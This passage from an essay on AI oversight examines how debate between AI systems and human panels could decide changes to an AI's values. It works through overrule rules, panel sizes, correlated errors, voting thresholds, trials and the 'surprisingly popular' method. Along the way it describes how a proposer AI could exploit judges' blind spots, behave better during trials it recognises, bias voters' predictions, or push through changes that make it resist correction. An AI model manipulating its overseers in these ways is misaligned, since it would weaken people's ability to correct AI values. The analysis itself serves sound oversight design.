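Debate therefore reduces people's shared errors without removing them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train an AI, and they expect reliable human judgement to be one of the hardest parts. They restrict their argument to AI research questions that don't involve value judgements. They also suggest letting debaters block the types of claim that people tend to get wrong.

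Irving's rule applies a similar idea when nobody knows in advance which claims those are. For a claim about a value change, it would work like this:

1. The organiser chooses a reference set of questions and a small share ε, such as 2%.
2. The opponent reads the proposer's claim and marks the questions on which it wants to overrule people. These can make up at most ε of the reference set.
3. The two AI systems debate the claim, which they break down into smaller questions for people to answer.
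4. If the debate reaches a marked question, the opponent can replace people's answer with any answer it likes. All other answers stand.

Suppose people are wrong on at most 2% of the reference set, and the proposer's claim is false. The opponent can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers, so the proposer can no longer win by exploiting those errors. The organiser doesn't need to know where the errors are, as long as the opponent can find them.

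But the opponent may also overturn correct answers, so a true claim wins only if the remaining answers still support it. If each question counts for 0.5% of the reference set, the opponent can overturn four answers. That is enough to defeat a claim with four separate lines of support that each depend on a different question. A claim with five such lines would still have one left and would win.

A factual claim about the welfare change could meet this standard. Past requests, a new trial, interviews with users and two independent reviews might all indicate that harmful delays are rare. The moral claim would be harder to support in this way, because the whole case may depend on whether it is acceptable to delay an adult's lawful plan for her own good. If so, the opponent needs to overturn only the answer to that question. Dai's analogy illustrated this problem. The rule protects the existing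 values against a narrow but persuasive case, but it will also block some good changes that have only one strong reason in their favour.

The opponent could not write out its marks for every possible question. Irving suggests freezing a copy of it and asking the copy about each question separately, so that earlier questions can't influence its replies. The organiser can then test the copy on random questions from the reference set to check that it doesn't mark too many. Irving notes that the copy would have to work out its strategy in advance, which could be very hard. The basic guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is less clear what the rule would achieve with real debaters.

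### What the share is a share of

The rule gives very different results depending on whether the reference set contains ordinary questions or the ones debaters ask. Suppose there are 100,000 equally common ordinary questions and people are wrong on 2,000 (2%) of them. The debaters steer towards unusual questions and use only 1,000 of the 100,000, and people are wrong on 500 of those. The organiser sets ε at 2%.

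| Reference set | Answers the opponent can overturn | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary questions | 2,000, including all 1,000 that come up | No false claim wins, but no true claim built on these questions wins either |
| 1,000 questions that come up | 20, leaving at least 480 wrong answers | A false claim can win |

In the first case, the opponent has enough marks to overturn every answer in the debate. A proposer with a true claim has to find an argument that uses a much wider range of ordinary questions. This pressure is useful if such an argument exists, but some true claims may depend on unusual questions.

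In the second case, the assumption behind the rule is false. People are wrong on half of the questions that come up, so the opponent could correct every error only if ε were 50%. A true claim would then have to survive the loss of any half of the answers, and few would. The organiser could record the debates and estimate the error rate on the questions that came up, but training may lead the debaters to ask different questions later.

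Someone who mainly fears false approvals is therefore safer using ordinary questions as the reference set. She then has to decide which questions about an AI's values are ordinary, and neither debater should have a say in that. An opponent that could add 100,000 trivial questions to the set would double the number of answers it can overturn, while a proposer that could remove half of the set would halve that number.

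## Choose the size of the group and the share of votes required

The organiser has to decide how many people vote and how many yes votes a change needs. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on misleading questions. She can't identify those questions in advance, so she needs a group size that does well on a mix of misleading and other questions.

### Why a few voters can beat many

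If voters have an accuracy of 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half, one voter is right 65.0% of the time. A majority of three is right 66.2% of the time, a majority of five 65.4%, and a very large group only 50%. Going from one voter to three adds 7.2 points on the easy questions and costs 4.8 on the misleading ones. Going from three to five adds only 1.9 points on the easy questions, because three voters already get nearly all of them right, and costs 3.5 on the others. In general, adding two voters to an odd number *n* changes the majority's accuracy by

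$$P_{n+2}-P_n=\binom{n}{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1)\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{(n+1)/2}$$

The last factor shrinks faster the further *p* is from one half, so the gains at 0.9 become negligible long before the losses at 0.4 do. The table shows the percentage of questions the majority gets right at those two accuracies as the share of misleading questions varies.

| Misleading questions | 1 voter | 3 | 5 | 11 | 101 | Best size |
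|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.0 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 11 |
| 10% | 85.0 | 91.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 90.2 | 7 |
| 20% | 80.0 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 65.0 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 3 |
| 75% | 52.5 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 43.5 | 26.6 | 1 |

If a proposer raises the share of misleading questions from 10% to 75%, the share of questions that the majority answers correctly falls from 90% to 27% for a panel of 101, and from 92% to 49% for a panel of five. With these accuracies, an organiser who chooses the smaller panel loses nothing on an ordinary ballot and limits the damage on a manipulated one.

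Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, studied this trade-off with simulations and mathematical analysis. Galesic (2017), in slides titled *Social learning strategies*, calls an environment friendly if accuracy on easy questions is further above one half than accuracy on difficult ones is below it. In friendly environments, moderate groups do best only if the average individual also beats chance over all the questions, and even that is not quite enough. For example, if each voter has a 0.9 chance of being right on 30% of questions and a 0.4 chance on the other 70%, one voter is right 55% of the time and a majority vote of three is right 54% of the time.

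Using other researchers' data, Galesic estimates accuracies of 0.88 and 0.34 for election forecasts, 0.81 and 0.41 for medicine, 0.86 and 0.43 for economics, and 0.86 and 0.38 for general knowledge. All four environments are friendly. She concludes that when surprising mistakes are possible, teams of five to nine can do as well as larger ones, or better. The Santa Fe Institute, where she works, says the best size is about five to seven randomly selected people.

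Nobody has made similar estimates for votes on an AI's values, and the advice reverses if voters do only slightly better than chance on the easy questions. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 0.55 on 70% of questions and 0.1 on the rest, one voter is right 41.5% of the time and a very large group is right 70% of the time. A small panel also helps little if the proposer controls the whole ballot. If voters have an accuracy of 0.3 on every question, a panel of five is right only 16% of the time.

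Galesic adds that a larger group does no harm when its members are diverse and it estimates a quantity by averaging their guesses. The organiser could therefore ask a large group what share of harmless requests the changed assistant would delay, and leave the yes-or-no decision to a small panel. Averaging would not remove any bias the members share.

### When some voters rely on the same text

Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, reached a similar result for animal groups. In their first model, each member follows one of two cues. One is private, so members see it independently, and it is right with probability *r*. The other looks the same to everyone who uses it. If a share *s* of the group relies on the private cue, a very large group is certain to be right only if

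$$s\,r>\tfrac12$$

Otherwise, the group is right only when the shared cue is right, even if most members ignore that cue.

The proposer's text can act as the shared cue. Suppose 60% of panellists use their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time, and 40% follow the text, which is also right 70% of the time. A voter is then right 82% of the time when the text is right and 42% when it is wrong. Overall, one voter is right 70% of the time, a panel of nine 78%, a panel of 101 about 72%, and a very large group 70%. Accuracy would keep rising with panel size only if fewer than 29% of panellists followed the text, the same threshold that Goodin and Spiekermann found for an opinion leader.

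Kao and Couzin's other model has a single cue, such as a smell in water, whose reliability rises or falls for the whole group with the current. In this model, the best group size is usually either one or very large. Larger groups always do better in 31% of possible environments in the first model, a third in the second, and under 8% when both complications occur together. The calculation weights every combination of reliabilities equally, so these shares don't estimate how often real groups go wrong.

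A rough way to express the effect of shared errors is the effective number of independent votes. If the correctness of any two votes has correlation ρ across proposals, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. In the example with the text, ρ is 0.16, so 101 votes count as about six, and no number of votes counts as more than 6.25. Even this is too generous as a guide to accuracy. Five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority 84% of the time, compared with 72% for the actual panel of 101. An organiser should use the effective number to see how little extra voters add, and not put it into Condorcet's formula.

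Correlation can also make a small jury worse than one person. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, give a formula for jurors who are equally accurate and equally correlated. For three jurors with accuracy *p* above one half, it reduces to

$$P_3-p=p(1-p)(2p-1)(1-3\rho)$$

so three do worse than one if the correlation exceeds one third. Kaniovski and Zaigraev then let jurors learn while they also grow more alike. With their baseline settings, juries of three or five end up less accurate than a single learner, and only juries of seven or more can do better. This is a theoretical result with assumed learning curves, but it gives an organiser some reason to draw a new panel for each ballot instead of keeping five people together for years.

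### Juries for debates between AIs

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, proposed human juries for AI debates in a February 2026 talk. The problem, as described in Voudouris (2026), *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, is that debaters can aim their arguments at a judge's blind spots. A jury helps if its members have different blind spots, but combining their votes can amplify the error if they share a bias. A longer 2026 paper by Voudouris and co-authors, cited by Carro and colleagues, calls this exploitation of blind spots "judge hacking" and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce it.

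Carro and colleagues tested the idea and found that majorities of three people did somewhat better than single readers of the same debates. Their experiments with AI judges provide more evidence about size and diversity. Enlarging AI panels from three to seven members brought no significant gain under any voting or discussion rule. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. That fall could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of panel was significant.

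In the uniform seven-member panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the diverse panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Forcing three copies of the same model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. These judges were AI models whose starting beliefs the researchers wrote into their instructions. The diverse panels combined different models with different invented personas, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It still suggests that an organiser should not require consensus from people who think alike.

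### Recruiting people who make different mistakes

Voters can be diverse in this sense without differing in ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can be equally accurate for different reasons. An organiser could recruit half a panel from the general public and half from nurses who work nights, expecting that the nurses won't picture the addict when they read the welfare proposal.

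Whether mixing the groups helps depends on how accurate each group is on the questions that mislead it. Suppose 60% of questions mislead neither group, 20% mislead only the public, and 20% mislead only the nurses. The majority of a very large panel drawn from one group would be right on 80% of the questions. If a misled group has an accuracy of 0.3 and the other group 0.8, a half-and-half panel averages 0.55 and its majority is right on every question. If the misled group's accuracy is 0.1, the average is 0.45 and the majority is right on only 60%, because the misled group outvotes the people who would have been right on their own. The organiser should therefore measure each group's accuracy in the audit before mixing them.

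She could also show panellists different arguments for the same change. In the earlier example, a single draft was convincing for one in six bad changes and half of the good ones. If five independent drafts each go to a fifth of a very large panel, a change passes only when at least three drafts are convincing. This cuts the share of bad changes approved from 17% to under 4%, and half of the good changes still pass. If the ballot has equal numbers of good and bad changes, 93% of the approved changes would be good instead of 75%.

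Five drafts by one AI will probably share some errors, so different authors would be better. The proposer must not choose which drafts to hand over or who reads them, because private messages from an interested party can make a majority less accurate. The organiser should assign the drafts at random and publish them all after the vote.

### Requiring more than half of the votes

A higher threshold protects people against a moderately popular bad change. The table assumes 101 voters, who each approve a bad change with probability 65% and a good one with probability 70%. The last column assumes that good and bad changes are equally common.

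| Rule | Votes needed | Bad change passes | Good change passes | Good, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| Two thirds | 68 | 35% | 76% | 68% |
| Three quarters | 76 | 2% | 15% | 89% |

The three-quarters rule stops nearly all the bad changes, but also 85% of the good ones. The organiser can do better with a larger panel. With 1,001 voters and a two-thirds rule, about 13% of bad changes and 99% of good ones pass. Voters still judge bad changes correctly only 35% of the time, but the vote share varies less in a larger panel, so a two-thirds threshold can usually separate bad changes, which average 65% support, from good ones, which average 70%.

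Requiring a larger share of votes helps only if good changes are more popular than bad ones. In the earlier example, where voters approved good changes 55% of the time and bad ones 65% of the time, a two-thirds rule with 101 voters would pass 35% of bad changes and under 1% of good ones. Nearly everything that passed would be bad, so raising the threshold would make an approval less trustworthy. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports simulations in which 90% majorities were right about 90% of the time and 55% majorities were hardly better than chance. But those simulations used randomly generated questions, and a proposer that knows the threshold can look for bad changes that 80% of people like.

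A high threshold also makes the existing values hard to change, whether or not anyone voted for them. Under the three-quarters rule, 26 of 101 voters can keep a value that the other 75 want to change. If a bad change gets through, a proposal to undo it that 70% of people support has only a 15% chance of passing under the same rule. The organiser could avoid this by letting a simple majority restore the previous version within, say, two years of a change.

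The best share of votes to require depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 80% of proposals are good and the approval rates are those in the table, a simple majority is best when a false approval does less than about 1.5 times the harm of a false rejection. Two thirds is best from there up to about seven times, and three quarters is best beyond that. This ratio of harms could easily exceed seven for a change that makes the AI harder to correct, and could fall below 1.5 for a repair to a dangerous fault.

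### Delays, trials and changes that expire

The organiser can reduce the harm from mistakes instead of blocking more changes. The simplest way is to wait a few months and vote again, but this helps only if something happens during the delay, such as critics publishing objections or a slower panel finishing its review. Otherwise, if a new panel reads the same text and 65% of people still like a bad change, it will pass again almost every time.

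A trial can produce new evidence. If a change is bad, testing it for six months on 1% of users, who have agreed to take part, causes a thousandth of the exposure that giving it to everyone for five years would. The main drawback is that the other users wait six months for each good change.

This comparison covers five years and assumes 80 good and 20 bad proposals of equal monthly importance, approved at the rates in the table. The three-quarters rule loses about 4,100 months of benefit by rejecting good changes and allows about 22 months of harm. A trial followed by a simple majority vote loses about 475 months of benefit. If the trial exposes half of the bad changes, the others cause about 540 months of harm, and the trial is better unless a month of harm is more than about seven times as bad as a month of lost benefit. If the trial exposes 90% of the bad changes, the threshold rises to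 about 40 times.

Trials are least likely to detect harms that appear slowly or that users don't notice. Someone whose assistant weakens her plans without her noticing may report that she is satisfied. A proposer that can recognise a trial might also behave better during it, so the organiser should choose the participants and measurements herself and hide them from the proposer as far as she can.

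Under reversible adoption, the change reaches everyone but expires after a fixed period unless a new panel renews it. Expiry is safer than a right to repeal because nobody has to organise a campaign to end a change that turns out badly. If experience lowers support from 65% to 40%, a panel of 101 renews the change only about 2% of the time. But if users never notice the harm and support stays at 65%, the panel renews it almost every time.

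The organiser also has to be able to reverse the change in practice. The developer must keep the earlier model and be able to run it, and users must not have come to depend on the new behaviour. Some changes make themselves harder to reverse, for example by making the AI resist correction or argue more forcefully in later votes. An expiry date gives little protection against these changes, so a high threshold is justified despite its drawbacks. For a change in how the assistant words its warnings, a simple majority and an expiry date should be enough.

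### The answer that is more popular than people expect

All these rules use only the votes. Prelec and colleagues also ask each person to predict how others will vote, then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People who know both figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a percentage between the two. If only 60% say "yes", that answer is less popular than predicted, and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

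Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Students judged state capitals, online workers answered general-knowledge questions, dermatologists diagnosed pictures of skin lesions, and students and art professionals priced artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge.

The general-knowledge result is probably the best guide to a manipulated ballot. Prelec and colleagues balanced those 80 questions so that the majority in a pilot was wrong on 39 of them. If the majority in the main study was wrong about as often, removing 14% of its errors would still leave wrong answers on about 42% of the questions. On most of these questions, the average prediction was close to an even split, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

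Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extended the method to rankings in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* and tested it on 720 people. The extended version outperformed conventional voting rules even when votes and predictions were each no better than guesses. An organiser could use it to compare several weightings of user welfare.

In a numerical example from Hosseini and colleagues, applied here to the welfare proposal, 40% of people vote no if the change is bad and 30% do if it is good. Voters know these figures and start with a 40% belief that the change is bad. On average, they predict about 34% no votes in either case. With 101 voters, the rule rejects the bad change about 88% of the time and approves the good one 82% of the time, while a simple majority would approve nearly everything. With eleven voters, the rates fall to 70% and 57%. The method therefore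 needs a larger panel than the five to nine people who suit a simple majority vote on a mixed ballot.

The rule also needs an informed minority who know that most people will disagree with them, and misled voters who expect wide agreement. In the earlier population, a tenth knew that the welfare change was bad, three tenths were sure that it was good, and the rest guessed, so 60% voted yes. If the informed predict 60% yes votes, the misled 90% and the guessers 50%, the average prediction is 63%. Yes gets fewer votes than predicted, so the rule correctly chooses no. But if the misled predicted only 75%, the average would be 58.5%, and the bad change would pass. If nobody on the panel understands what is wrong with a change, the votes and predictions contain no information about the flaw. Prelec and colleagues accept this limit, and note that the best answer on the available evidence can be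 wrong if that evidence is misleading.

They also warn that a voter could help an option by predicting fewer votes for it than they really expect, and suggest payments that reward honest answers. A proposer could exploit the same weakness by adding one sentence to its case, claiming that most people will find the change hard to accept. Voters may then predict fewer yes votes, which makes yes more likely to be surprisingly popular. In the example above, the bad change passes if that sentence leads the guessers to predict 39% yes votes instead of 50%.

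Overruling a majority also needs a justification that the losing side can accept. Sebastian Seung, one of the method's inventors, told Princeton Engineering that the method is elitist because it looks for experts, but democratic because anyone could be one. That may not satisfy 60 voters who lose to 41 because of a prediction. For now, the rule seems more useful for flagging a majority that may be wrong than for overruling it. The organiser can collect votes and predictions before panellists read the proposer's case, and send the change to the slower panel if most people vote yes but "no" is surprisingly popular.
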